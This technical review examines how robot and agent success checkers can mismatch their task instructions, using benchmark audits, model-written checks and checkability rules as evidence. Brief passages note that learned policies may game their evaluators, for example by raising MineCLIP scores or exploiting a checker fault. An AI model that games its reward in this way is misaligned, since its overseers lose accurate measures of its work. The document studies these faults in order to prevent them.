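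In an audit of 100 tasks, 58 passed on the first try. Another 15 passed when the simulation was run again, and 8 more passed after automatic corrections to the starting scene. People fixed the remaining 19 in a minute or two each. All the tasks used objects and actions that the system already supported, so the results might be worse for tasks with less familiar objects or actions.

The audit measures how often the parts of the system eventually agree, but not how often an accepted task has the right success conditions. Qin and colleagues also did not test a version in which one agent writes both parts, so the benefit of separating them is unknown. The separation is also incomplete. If the first stage misinterprets "heat gently", both agents receive the same misinterpretation, and only the visual reviewer could notice it.

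Builders can use both approaches, comparing independent criteria to find mistakes before the robot starts and then using one agreed criterion to label the attempts. Suppose the proposer's criterion is wrong for 20 of 100 tasks. A second model, given only the instruction, writes its own criterion for each task. It makes the same mistake as the proposer on 8 of the 20 tasks and disagrees on the other 12. It also disagrees, wrongly, on 10 of the 80 good tasks. If the system sets aside all 22 disagreements, it keeps 78 tasks, of which 8 have a bad criterion. The error rate falls from 20% to about 10%, but the system also sets aside 10 good tasks, which somebody could review.

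If the system skips this comparison and simply lets the second model judge the attempts, the same disagreements become wrong labels.

### Why a predicate is harder to check on a real robot

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. It finds that checks on the final state are essentially confined to simulation, because they depend on the exact position and orientation of each object, which a real robot has to estimate from images.

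Even when the tolerance is precise, measurement error can make the checker return the wrong result. Suppose an object must be within 10 cm of its destination, and the camera's distance estimates have random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. An object that is actually 10.5 cm away will pass about 31% of the time. The checker could instead return success only below 8 cm, failure above 12 cm, and "unclear" in between. An object beyond the 10 cm limit would then pass at most about 2% of the time. This wouldn't help if the camera were badly aligned, since every estimate could be wrong in the same direction, or if the cupboard door hid the object completely.

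Exact positions don't guarantee a correct criterion either. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) found that checkers in simulated benchmarks produced both false successes and false failures. Wan and colleagues also point out that systems in which a model writes the rules may test only whether the code runs. Their example is Code-as-Monitor, which generates code to watch for violations while a robot works but doesn't compare that code with the task's requirements.

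### What a real robot can use instead

The simplest substitute for a predicate is a question about an image, as in SOAR. Wang and colleagues also use a language model to turn each task into such a question. For example, "Move the red object from the cloth to the table" becomes "Is the red object on the cloth or the table?" Neither answer fits if the object is on the floor. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately the judge answers these questions, and their results on the real robot are only qualitative.

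The proposer could write these questions as part of the task, one for each condition. For the counter, the judge would answer separately whether mug 1, mug 2 and the cereal are in the cupboard, whether the letters are at the far end, and whether the gripper is empty. Suppose it answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It will reject about 14% of real successes, because all five answers have to be right. It will pass only about 3% of attempts that fail on a single condition, so it suits a system that trains only on successes.

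Builders can also define common actions once and reuse the definitions. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), the judge can answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Under its prompt, "pick up" requires the object to touch the gripper and not the table, and "put in" requires the object to touch the container and not the gripper. These definitions make the judge more consistent, but they have gaps. A ball resting against the outside of a box touches the box and not the gripper, so it meets the definition of "put in". Builders would find this gap if they included a similar case among the outcomes that should fail.

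Some conditions take more than one image to check. Paired images from before and after the attempt, like those in FIND, can show that the robot changed something. A third image a few seconds later can show whether the result held. When success depends on the steps along the way, the judge needs a video. In *Mulligan*, a vision-language model marks the stages of each attempt from video, without information about which policy produced it. *Mulligan* fixes the success criteria before the evaluation, and where a person has labelled an attempt, that label replaces the model's.

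## Whether written success checks match their instructions

An audit of three simulated robot benchmarks found at least one clear mismatch between the instruction and the success checker in about a third of the tasks. For most policies the mismatches changed only a few percent of the verdicts, but on some tasks they accounted for most of the recorded successes. For short robot tasks, language models have written checks that agree closely with the official ones. Researchers have tested model-written checks harder in software, where the checks often reject correct work.

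### How SimAudit finds mismatches

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, published in November 2026, presents SimAudit, a method that uses language models to audit success checkers. It looks for *phantom successes*, where the checker accepts an attempt in which the robot didn't carry out the instruction, and *silent failures*, where the checker rejects an attempt in which the robot did. The standard in both cases is what a person would decide after reading the instruction and looking at the scene.

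Benchmark builders can test a checker by confirming that it accepts an expert demonstration. RoboTwin 2.0, one of the three benchmarks, keeps a starting scene only if a scripted expert can pass the check from it. This shows that the checker accepts one way of doing the task, but a learned policy may stop halfway or do the task differently. SimAudit therefore looks for scenes that the demonstrations never reach.

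For each task, a language model reads only the instruction and describes what must be true for the task to count as done. It then reads only the checker's code and describes what the checker accepts. Writing the two descriptions separately makes the code less likely to influence how the model interprets the instruction.

The model uses the differences to propose up to four scenes in which the checker's verdict should be wrong. One task was to place an object on a stand. The checker required the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the last command to each gripper to be "open". It didn't test the object's height or whether the object touched the stand, so the model predicted that an object still in the air would pass.

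The model then writes a short program that creates the scene in the simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible, and runs the unmodified checker. In this case, the robot carried a computer mouse over the stand and received the command to open its gripper. The checker returned success at the next step, which ended the attempt while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

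Finally, a separate vision-language model reviews images of the scene along with the instruction and the checker's verdicts, but not the code. It rejects a case if the scene could exist only because the program had artificially moved an object into place, if the images don't show the claimed scene, or if the checker's verdict was reasonable after all.

The model proposed 568 scenes for 142 tasks, and the checker returned the predicted verdict in 183 scenes. After review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks, of which 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures. Two people confirmed all 61 defects and found no real defects in a random sample of 50 rejected cases.

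The 61 defects are therefore probably real, but the other 93 checkers aren't necessarily correct. SimAudit tried only four scenes per task and counted a defect only if the pictures made the mistake obvious.

### Five causes

The researchers gave each defect one main cause:

| Cause | Phantom successes | Silent failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | 0 | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it 3 cm |
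| Unstated requirement | 0 | 15 | The robot picks up two bottles as instructed but fails because they aren't at the centre of the table |
| Proxy signal | 10 | 6 | An object counts as released once the gripper receives the command to open |
| Loose geometry | 10 | 0 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Transient success | 3 | 0 | A stack of three blocks counts although it is already toppling |

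A *missing condition* is something the instruction requires but the checker doesn't test, and an *unstated requirement* is something the checker tests but the instruction doesn't require. *Loose geometry* means the checker's region or threshold is too generous. A *transient success* meets the criterion only for a moment. The toppling stack, for example, stopped meeting it within 60 milliseconds, but the benchmark had already recorded a success. The schema fields for tolerances, evidence and holding time would prompt a proposer to account for several of these problems, though it could still fill in the fields badly.

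A *proxy signal* is something a checker measures in place of the condition it is meant to test, and it can pass failed attempts or fail successful ones. RoboTwin's checkers read the last command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers, and they treat the gripper as open only if that command was above 0.8. An attempt that leaves the cup standing on its coaster, with the arm withdrawn, can still fail because the policy sent 0.7.

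In ten of RoboTwin's phantom successes, the checker returned success while the robot was still holding the object. When the researchers let those ten attempts continue, every object ended up in the right place. The early verdict would be correct for a policy that always went on to release the object, but a policy that stopped at that point would leave an identical record. Anyone who trained on such recordings would have no examples of the robot letting go.

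The three benchmarks had different faults. RoboTwin had 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures. RoboCasa365 had 17 phantom successes and 1 silent failure, partly because many of its tasks share code that tests only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in the colander. RoboDojo had 3 phantom successes and 9 silent failures. Its checks often required a particular orientation for objects that look the same after a half turn, such as the digit 8. Builders therefore can't assume that written checks are generally too lenient or too strict.

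### How much the defects changed the results

The researchers repaired the checkers, then scored the same attempts by released policies with both the original checkers and the repaired ones. The repaired checkers measure whether the gripper's fingers press on the object, test only what the instruction asks for, and require success to last for one second. The repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 expert attempts, so the repairs probably didn't make the tasks harder than intended.

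| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Verdicts changed, by policy | Effect on success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | 3.1% to 5.6% | Fell |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with known defects | 0% to 6.1% | Fell or stayed the same |
| RoboDojo | 11 with known defects | 0.9% to 9.1% | Rose |

The 9.1% figure is for a policy called VPP, and it means that ten of 110 attempts changed from failure to success. All 110 attempts were at tasks with known defects, so the share for the whole benchmark could well be lower.

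Repairing the checkers didn't change the order of the policies on any of the three benchmarks, but it did change some of the gaps between them. On RoboDojo, VPP trailed the leading policy by 5.5 percentage points under the original checkers and by 0.9 points, or one attempt, under the repaired ones.

Success rates on individual tasks changed far more. In RoboTwin's "click bell", the simulator can report contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so the checker can count a success when the gripper stops above the bell without touching it. With the repaired checker, the success rate of a policy called X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%. π₀.₅ lost all its successes, while LingBot-VA kept all of its own.

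A faulty checker on one task in 50 has little effect on a benchmark average, but it matters to a robot that trains on its own labelled successes. At least 75 of every 95 attempts that X-VLA passed under the original checker were phantom successes, so most of the training examples for this task would show the robot not touching the bell. Silent failures can instead remove good examples. Evo-1 had no recorded successes at placing a stapler on a pad, because it left the stapler a few degrees off a required angle that the instruction didn't mention. Most of its attempts succeeded under the repaired checker, but a system that kept only the successes labelled by the original checker would have discarded them all.

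Defects can also change which policy looks best on a single task. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, audited seven benchmarks by hand and found 22 bugs and four design limitations. They compared a policy with faster approximations of itself, which should rarely do better than the original. One instruction was to put a shoe on a mat, but the checker also required the toe to point left. Accepting both directions raised the original policy's success rate from 65% to 74% and a faster version's from 68% to 69%, which put the original ahead.

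Changing a numerical tolerance could also reverse which policy scored higher. In a scanning task with a tolerance of 25 mm, the original policy scored 31% and a faster version scored 36%. When the tolerance was 50 mm, the original led by 58% to 50%. Such reversals are easier to produce when the policies are nearly identical and the comparison covers one task, which may be why SimAudit's repairs didn't change the overall rankings. On one group of tasks, Chen and colleagues' fixes moved the original policy from joint last to first, but this reversal means little because all four versions were within about one point of each other before and after. The more important result is that the fixes raised all four from below 1% to above 52%.

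### What carries over to self-proposed tasks

People wrote SimAudit's checkers for fixed benchmark tasks, so 49 defective tasks in 142 does not estimate how often a proposer's own checks would be wrong. Those checks might be wrong more often, because nobody reviews each one and there is usually no scripted expert to test them with, or less often, because a proposer writes the instruction and the check together and can change either.

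The causes are more likely to carry over. A proposer that builds its checks from a simulator's ready-made functions would inherit any loose geometric criteria in them. It could also add a requirement that seems natural to the check but leave it out of the instruction.

Builders could use SimAudit on self-proposed tasks in a simulator, since it needs only the instruction, the code and the simulator. It cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task on average, so auditing 100 new tasks one after another would cost $78 and take 30 hours. Auditing tasks in a real kitchen is harder, because no program can create a chosen scene there. Somebody would have to arrange the objects by hand, or the builders would have to settle for recorded attempts.

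Vague instructions are a bigger obstacle for SimAudit, which discards a case if the scene that the checker accepts is a reasonable success. For "tidy the counter", a checker that accepts a neat row of mugs might pass the audit even if the owner wanted a bare counter. The audit can find a check that no sensible reading of the instruction supports, but it can't show which of two sensible readings the owner meant.

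A mismatch also doesn't show whether the instruction or the check needs to change. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, the software took an instruction from an old file name and told the policy to turn on a stove, but the checker required the stove to be off. In another, the instruction was only to grab a red block with the left arm, but the checker required the robot to pass the block to its right arm and place it on a pad. Loosening that checker to match the instruction would have removed most of the task. SimAudit always repairs the checker, but for a self-proposed task it may be better to rewrite the instruction.

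*RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), which generates simulated robot tasks, has a model compare each success check with its instruction in both directions. The model must match every condition in the code that concerns the task's meaning to a clause in the instruction, which should reveal unstated requirements. It must also match every outcome in the instruction to a measurement in the code, which should reveal missing conditions. The prompt includes a warning that a program can print a measurement without using it in the verdict. Comparing text and code might still miss the problem with the bell, because a contact test can look right to anyone who hasn't seen the gap.

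### Checks that models write for robots

*SEES* tests model-written checks on a larger scale. The system finds the steps a simulated robot fails most often and has the robot practise them. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a success predicate for each step, using the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and documentation for the simulator's functions.

The researchers compared these predicates with RoboCasa365's official ones on 900 attempts, 50 at each of 18 short tasks:

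| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy | Agreement at individual moments | 97.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of agreement on successful and on unsuccessful moments | 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of officially successful moments that the model's predicate accepts | 96.4% |
| Episode agreement | Same final verdict on the whole attempt | 95.9% |

The written predicates agree with the official verdicts far more often than expected by chance. The same policy succeeds at about 47% of these tasks, so a predicate that always returned failure would agree with the official verdict only about 53% of the time. The written predicates disagreed with the official verdicts on about 37 attempts, all in five tasks, or roughly 15% of the attempts at those five.

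When the model's predicates disagreed with the official ones, they had almost always rejected a scene that the official ones accepted. Recall was 96.4% and balanced accuracy was 98.2%, so agreement on unsuccessful moments must have been close to 100%.

This could mean that the model's predicates were too strict, or that the official checkers were too lenient. The checkers may have been too lenient because 17 of the 18 defects that SimAudit found in RoboCasa365 were phantom successes. If so, even a perfect predicate would have rejected some attempts that the checkers passed. Deciding between the two explanations would require looking at the disputed attempts.

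Both predicates may also be wrong on attempts where they agree. GPT-5.6 Sol could have called the same loose placement functions as the official code, in which case both would accept the fruit beside the colander. Suppose the official predicates are wrong on 3% of attempts. With 4.1% disagreement, the model's predicates could be wrong on between 1.1% and 7.1%, depending on how far their errors overlap. High agreement rules out a very bad predicate, but it can't show that a predicate is as good as the official one, or better.

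Over three rounds of practice, training on the model's predicates raised one policy's success rate on the short tasks from 47.2% to 55.7% and a stronger policy's from 66.4% to 70.3%. The benchmark's own checks produced these scores, so the policies hadn't merely learned to satisfy the model's predicates, though they could still have learned to exploit a fault that both sets of checks share.

The instructions in this test were short and the tasks came from a benchmark, so SEES gives little evidence about vague tasks that a model invents. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) had models write evaluations for industrial robot tasks and tested the evaluations without a policy. For example, it ran each simulation with the robot idle, to catch tasks that complete themselves. Such tests can't show whether an evaluation matches what the user meant. In trials of moving a single tote, the models' mistakes came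 from ambiguous completion criteria and from conditions the models had added.

A task can pass an automatic test and still be the wrong task. In an older example, *FACTORSIM* (Sun, Harini and colleagues, 2024), language models generated simulated tasks from short descriptions. A task counted as completed if a scripted robot could collect 99% of the available reward in half of its attempts. A model asked to "build a wheel" might specify a block arrangement that looked nothing like a wheel, and the scripted robot could still complete the task.

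The test could also reject a valid task. In "build ball pit", the robot had to fill a container with balls, and it often failed because the balls rolled out of its view. The researchers therefore added a "human pass rate", for which people inspected every task that ran and decided whether it matched its description. People would struggle to inspect every task from a robot that proposes them all day, but they could inspect a sample.

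### Stricter tests in software

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checks that 19 models wrote for 222 software tasks. Each model received only what an agent doing the task would receive, and wrote a program to grade attempts. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including correct solutions in unusual forms and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the 19 models in the main comparison. Its checks accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. The benchmark rescales balanced accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100, and on this scale the models ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. All of them were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2%). On the tasks most like a robot's, where the check examines an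 agent's actions or the resulting state, the models' checks accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions on average.

Checks that rejected every case, correct or not, produced 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections in the records of nine models. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so its check rejected all nine correct solutions. In a shopping task, a keyword list for office items omitted headphones. Both are unstated requirements in SimAudit's terms.

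The models could test their checks before submitting them. The researchers examined 16 faulty checks. In half of them, the model had tested only solutions that already met the extra condition. In the other half, the model never got a correct solution to pass but submitted the check anyway.

A success check that rejects every outcome would leave the robot with no training examples for that task. Testing the check on one outcome that should pass would reveal this fault, but finding narrower mistakes requires testing several different ones.

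In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to get better checks from the same models. Their system gives the model a list of the evidence that the check will receive, a library of domain rules and nine principles for writing checks, one of which is to make each comparison as loose as possible while still excluding wrong answers. On customer-service tasks, the checks agreed with the official verdicts with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven other set-ups using the same model. On the other three benchmarks that the researchers scored by running programs, the lead was 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of the same set-up differed by as much as 0.08, so some of these leads could be due to chance.

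The principles mattered most. Without them, kappa on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the model used the extra information to add conditions and then rejected more correct attempts. Even the full system was strict on a benchmark of command-line tasks, where its checks rejected 97% of the attempts in which the agent did nothing but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

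The official checks that Zhang and colleagues audited were more often too lenient. In one coding benchmark, the reference solution still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks after the researchers removed part of it. The researchers excluded the faulty verdicts they found before measuring agreement, but they acknowledge that if some lenient verdicts remained, a model's check would lose marks for being correctly strict, as in SEES. *Veritas* and *VerifierBench* also share three authors and two source benchmarks, so they aren't fully independent evidence that models err towards strictness.

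Differences in the test cases probably explain much of the gap between these results and the 95.9% agreement in SEES. All 900 of SEES's attempts came from one policy that learned from demonstrations, so few probably reached the goal by an unusual route. *VerifierBench* includes correct solutions that its researchers deliberately varied. Running SimAudit on SEES's predicates would test them in a comparable way, using scenes the policy never reached.

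## Which tasks a checkability rule excludes

Requiring every task to have a checkable criterion can exclude hardly any tasks or about half of them, depending on what the system can inspect and what its builders want the robot to do. Some excluded tasks would become checkable with just one more sensor. Others depend on taste or on how the robot does the job, and giving them an exact criterion changes the task. Builders have several ways to keep such tasks, but researchers have tested most of these methods only in games, simulators or office software.

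### Voyager's ban on building and placing

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players mine blocks, craft tools and build things. GPT-4 proposes the next task and writes code to carry it out. A separate copy of GPT-4 then judges the attempt from a text description of the player's state, which includes the inventory, equipment, position and health. The description replaces screenshots because the version of GPT-4 available at the time didn't accept image input.

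The proposer's prompt therefore includes this rule: "Tasks that require information beyond the player's status to verify should be avoided." It gives two examples of such tasks, placing four torches and digging a hole of 2 by 1 by 2 blocks, which both require looking at the screen to verify. The prompt also instructs GPT-4 to avoid all placing, building, planting and trading tasks.

The rule excludes the torch and hole tasks because the judge can't see the screen, not because their wording is vague. Anyone who could see it could count the torches and measure the hole. The rule also excludes more tasks than its stated reason justifies. If the agent trades for an emerald, for example, the emerald appears in its inventory, although the inventory doesn't show how it got there.

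*Voyager*'s prompts also give other reasons to avoid building. One rule forbids shelters because the player should explore instead of staying in one place, and a second prompt describes building tasks as too hard. With human help, *Voyager* built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game's world. People either pointed out mistakes in the structure, which supplied the evidence the agent lacked, or divided the job into smaller steps. The demonstration doesn't show which kind of help mattered more.

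The agent still placed blocks despite the ban, because it had to put down a crafting table before it could make most tools. So a robot can still practise an excluded action as a step in a permitted task.

Within these limits, the agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. Removing the judge cut the number by 73%. The researchers removed or replaced six parts of the system in turn, but not the ban on uncheckable tasks, so the ban's effect on the agent's progress is unknown.

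### MineDojo's creative tasks

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes both kinds of task in its Minecraft benchmark. Each of its 1,581 "programmatic" tasks, such as crafting a gold pickaxe, has a function that returns success or failure from the state of the game. Its 1,560 "creative" tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", have no simple test. The researchers wrote 216 of the creative tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got 302 from GPT-3.

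A checkability rule would have removed about half of this benchmark. The researchers deliberately looked for creative tasks, so this share doesn't estimate how many useful tasks are uncheckable. But they say that the programmatic tasks, which the rule would keep, tend to be narrower in scope and less varied in language.

Fan and colleagues scored creative tasks with MineCLIP, a model they trained on narrated YouTube videos. It measures how well 16 frames of play match a task's description, and a score above a threshold counts as success. They compared its classifications with human labels on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of four tasks, and its F1 score was at least 0.97 on every task.

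The four tasks were finding an ocean, finding a Nether portal, digging a hole and laying carpet. All have fairly plain outcomes, so the result is weak evidence about tasks like building a haunted house. The researchers also used MineCLIP to reward the agent during training and to score it afterwards, so the agent may partly have learned to get high MineCLIP scores.

Whether a task is checkable depends on the system as well as the task. MineDojo classes finding an ocean as a creative task, but Voyager's judge could have checked it, because the player's status in Voyager includes the type of terrain and "ocean" is one of the possible values. Voyager did not allow digging a hole as a task, yet MineCLIP could recognise it from images almost perfectly.

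### Task lists that are narrow for other reasons

Builders also narrow their task lists for reasons unrelated to grading. In *GENSIM*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) started with ten simulated tabletop tasks written by people and used GPT-4 to expand them to more than 100. Many of the new tasks involved matching colours and moving objects from one place to another, while tasks with rope or piles of small objects were rarer. The researchers attribute this to how GPT-4 built new tasks from earlier ones, a process that favoured types of task that were already common.

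To improve success rates, the researchers also left out tasks they considered too complicated, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their real robot had only a suction cup, which further limited the tasks it could do. A program could easily check whether the Tower of Hanoi had been solved, so a checkability rule wouldn't have excluded it, and a narrow task list isn't evidence that such a rule made it narrow.

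GenSim also provides some of the best evidence that variety matters. Wang and colleagues trained policies on different sets of simulated tasks, adapted them with a little real data, and tested each on 12 real tasks with ten trials per task:

| Simulated training tasks | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| The original human-written tasks | 39.2% |
| 50 GenSim tasks | 46.7% |
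| 70 GenSim tasks | 62.5% |

In simulation, a policy trained only on the ten original tasks succeeded in less than 5% of its attempts at GPT-4's tasks. Adding more pick-and-place tasks with exact goals to the training helped a lot, so builders can get much of the benefit of variety without vague tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether tasks that are harder to check would have helped more.

### What a check leaves out

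A builder can often write some check for a difficult task, but the check may leave out the point of the task:

| What the task depends on | Example | A possible check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Arrange the plants to look better | The plants are evenly spaced | The owner's opinion |
| Manner | Slice the potato with the knife | The potato is in slices | Whether the robot used the knife |
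| Many acceptable results | Build a castle | The building matches one chosen castle | All the other good castles |
| Something out of view | Put the mugs in a closed cupboard | A camera inside the cupboard shows the mugs | Nothing |

Sometimes only part of a task depends on taste. One of MineDojo's examples is to build "an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool". A program could check for the floors and the pool, so most of the task would remain without "epic", whereas the task with the plants is entirely about appearance.

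The potato example comes from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 proposed tasks in a simulated kitchen and wrote the object states that would prove success. The check requires the potato to come into view, then the knife, and then the potato to be sliced, but it doesn't require the robot to pick up the knife. Checking several states in order can still capture some processes. For picking up an apple and putting it down, the check requires the apple to be in the robot's grip and then out of it.

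A task with many acceptable results is easy to check if the results share a simple feature. Letters moved to the far end of the counter can be in a heap or a stack, and a program only has to check that they are there. Sometimes the shared feature is what the result does. For "make an automated mining machine", another MineDojo task, a program could test whether ore accumulates while the player stands still. There is no such test for a castle, and a robot that had to match one chosen castle would learn only to copy it.

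Tasks whose results the system can't see are the easiest to bring back, because they need a sensor rather than a new definition of success. Losing them may also matter most, since they can include skills as basic as placing an object.

Many loosely worded tasks, even some cleaning tasks, belong in none of these groups and lose nothing by being made exact. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which language models invent simulated tasks. One of them is to clean up a construction site, and its description specifies five bricks, five pieces of scrap metal and five planks, with a bin for each material.

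The check for that task is much looser than its description. It counts a piece as placed once the robot has touched it and the piece has touched the right bin, even if it then falls to the ground. The code also makes each bin a solid block, so nothing can go inside. Both are faults in the program, and making the task exact doesn't require either of them.

### Proposing tasks before looking at the checks

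If the proposer sees which checks are available, it may suggest only tasks that are already easy to check. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) avoids this by having a model propose tasks for desktop software without basing them on the existing checks. The system keeps a task if an existing check covers it. If the software stores the relevant information but no check reads it yet, the system writes a new check.

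This produced 1,000 tasks across 33 applications. The researchers set aside 17 others because code couldn't fully verify at least one condition, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. The number was this low partly because desktop software keeps most of its state in a form another program can read. The system had also already rejected proposals that were too simple or needed files it couldn't create, so the 17 can't be used to calculate what share of all the model's proposals were uncheckable.

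Applying the rule after tasks have been proposed lets developers count what it excludes. Voyager instead tells GPT-4 not to propose building tasks, so there is no record of the ones it would have suggested.

New checks also need testing. In trials with 450 simple tasks, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements to faulty checks, and their system repaired 68 of them. The final checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that judged from screenshots agreed on 95. The main experiments don't test what happens when the proposer sees the checks first, so they don't show whether proposing tasks before seeing the checks adds variety. Some preference for checkable tasks also remains, because the researchers fill gaps in the task list starting with tasks they can verify reliably.

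Extending the checks is harder for a robot because it might require a camera in a cupboard rather than a few lines of code. But builders could let the model propose tasks freely and record why each rejected task fails the checkability rule. If 30 of 40 rejected tasks fail only because the robot can't see inside cupboards, a camera there is probably worth installing.

### Choosing interesting tasks that code can check

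Changing a number in an exact task easily produces dull variations of it. Zhang and colleagues tested a way to avoid this in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 variations, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks they assumed the agent would always fail. One version of the system favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. Another also used GPT-3 to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and almost never chose the others.

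The first version learned 9 of the 15 interesting tasks and the second learned 14, where learning a task meant succeeding at least 20% of the time. The second version also learned more tasks overall, 82 against 55, even though it mostly skipped the repeats. But the dull tasks were obvious repeats, so GPT-3 could easily tell them from the interesting ones.

In the simulated kitchen, the agent learned 13 tasks when GPT-4 proposed them, compared with 2 when the system generated tasks at random and then favoured those with changing success rates. Many of the random tasks were far too hard, so the gain may have come more from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks than from it proposing more interesting ones.

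Faldor and colleagues extend the idea by having language models write the whole simulated world along with a function that tests for success. Their system compares each new task with earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. It produced more varied tasks than versions that lacked either the record of earlier tasks or the check for interesting differences. They ran each version only three times, and they measured variety from the tasks' descriptions and code rather than from what the robot learned.

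In a study with 50 people, human judgments matched the success function 72.7% of the time. Errors in that function could narrow the range of later tasks, because the proposer also uses past failures. After the robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out pushing. That is sensible if the robot really failed, but a faulty check could have led the system to drop pushing after a successful attempt.

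Neither system brings back tasks that code can't check. Faldor and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could eventually judge tasks such as tidying a room or doing a backflip, but the models they tried in 2024 weren't accurate enough. They may have reduced accuracy by instructing the judge, when unsure, both to make an educated guess and to report failure. Current models are much better judges of plain tasks, so the idea is worth testing again.

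Tasks may also stop being interesting while still scoring well for interest. Zhang and colleagues expect that a proposer trained to score well on a model of human interest would find weaknesses in the model. They suggest updating that model with new human ratings.

### Grading without a single yes-or-no check

Wei and colleagues use a graded rubric that scores each attempt by the share of checks it passes, with an average of about seven checks per task. GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of the tasks but earned 88.4% of the available credit, so many of its failed attempts still passed most of their checks.

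Partial credit can also reward a robot for doing nothing. Two of the five conditions in the rewritten counter task, the letters' position and the empty gripper, are true from the start, so a robot that never moves scores 40%. Builders could fix this by giving credit only for conditions that were false at the start, and deducting it if the robot makes a true condition false. Someone still has to decide what the rubric measures for a task that depends on taste.

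People could instead rate a small share of the attempts. FIND's robot made 456 attempts in six hours, so rating 5% of them would mean watching about 23. This works well when the owner's opinion is the criterion for success. But it provides few labels for training, and a success rate of 50% estimated from 23 ratings has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

A *goal image* shows the result the robot should produce. An owner could photograph the plants in an arrangement they like, without explaining why. But a photograph also fixes details that don't matter, such as which of two identical pots is on the left, and it can't show how the robot should do the job. SOAR's robots moved towards drawn images, but SOAR judged success with a separate question, so the robots' improvement doesn't show that an image would be a good success criterion for tidying.

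After an attempt, *hindsight relabelling* changes the instruction to match what the robot did. Suppose the robot is told to tidy the counter and puts everything in a drawer. The system can store the recording as a successful example of "put everything from the counter in the drawer", and nobody has to decide whether that counts as tidying. SOAR does something similar with images by training on frames that the robot reached.

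The new description has to be accurate, though. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had to write an instruction from a list of object states that ended with a knife in a pot, but it told the robot to put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. Describing a video is harder because the model must first work out what happened, although current models are much better than GPT-4 was.

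Relabelling is also limited to what the robot already does. If the robot only nudges the mugs, the system will collect many correct examples of nudging mugs, but the policy won't learn what the owner means by "tidy", or that the owner dislikes finding everything in a drawer.

### How much early training loses

At first, dull tasks with exact success conditions may be nearly all a robot needs. Tidying a counter is mostly grasping, carrying and placing, and the robot can practise each of these with a clear criterion for success. Before practice, FIND's policy failed nearly half the time even on plain tasks, so it had plenty to learn without attempting vague ones. GenSim's results also suggest that builders should first add more kinds of task with exact success conditions.

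The loss can grow over time, however, because proposers often use earlier tasks as examples, so whatever is missing from the early tasks may also be missing from later ones. Tasks with exact success conditions also tend to test the end state, which does little to reward careful execution, and many of the attempts that passed in Valle and colleagues' study were clumsy.

Early on, a checkability rule probably does the least harm by excluding tasks that depend on taste, because the robot makes much the same movements whichever arrangement the owner prefers. Excluding tasks that depend on manner probably does more harm, since a robot that practises carelessly may have to unlearn the habit.

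A direct test would give two robots the same proposer and the same hours of practice, but apply the checkability rule to only one of them. People would grade both robots on new tasks, including kinds that the rule excludes. The experiments in *OMNI* and *OMNI-EPIC* can't replace this test, because every version they compare uses code to check success.

Builders can also use the rule to decide which recordings get labels, instead of which tasks the robot attempts. The robot could then attempt some tasks that nobody can check, and builders would store those recordings unlabelled. If a tenth of FIND's 456 attempts went to such tasks, about 410 would remain for tasks that can be checked.
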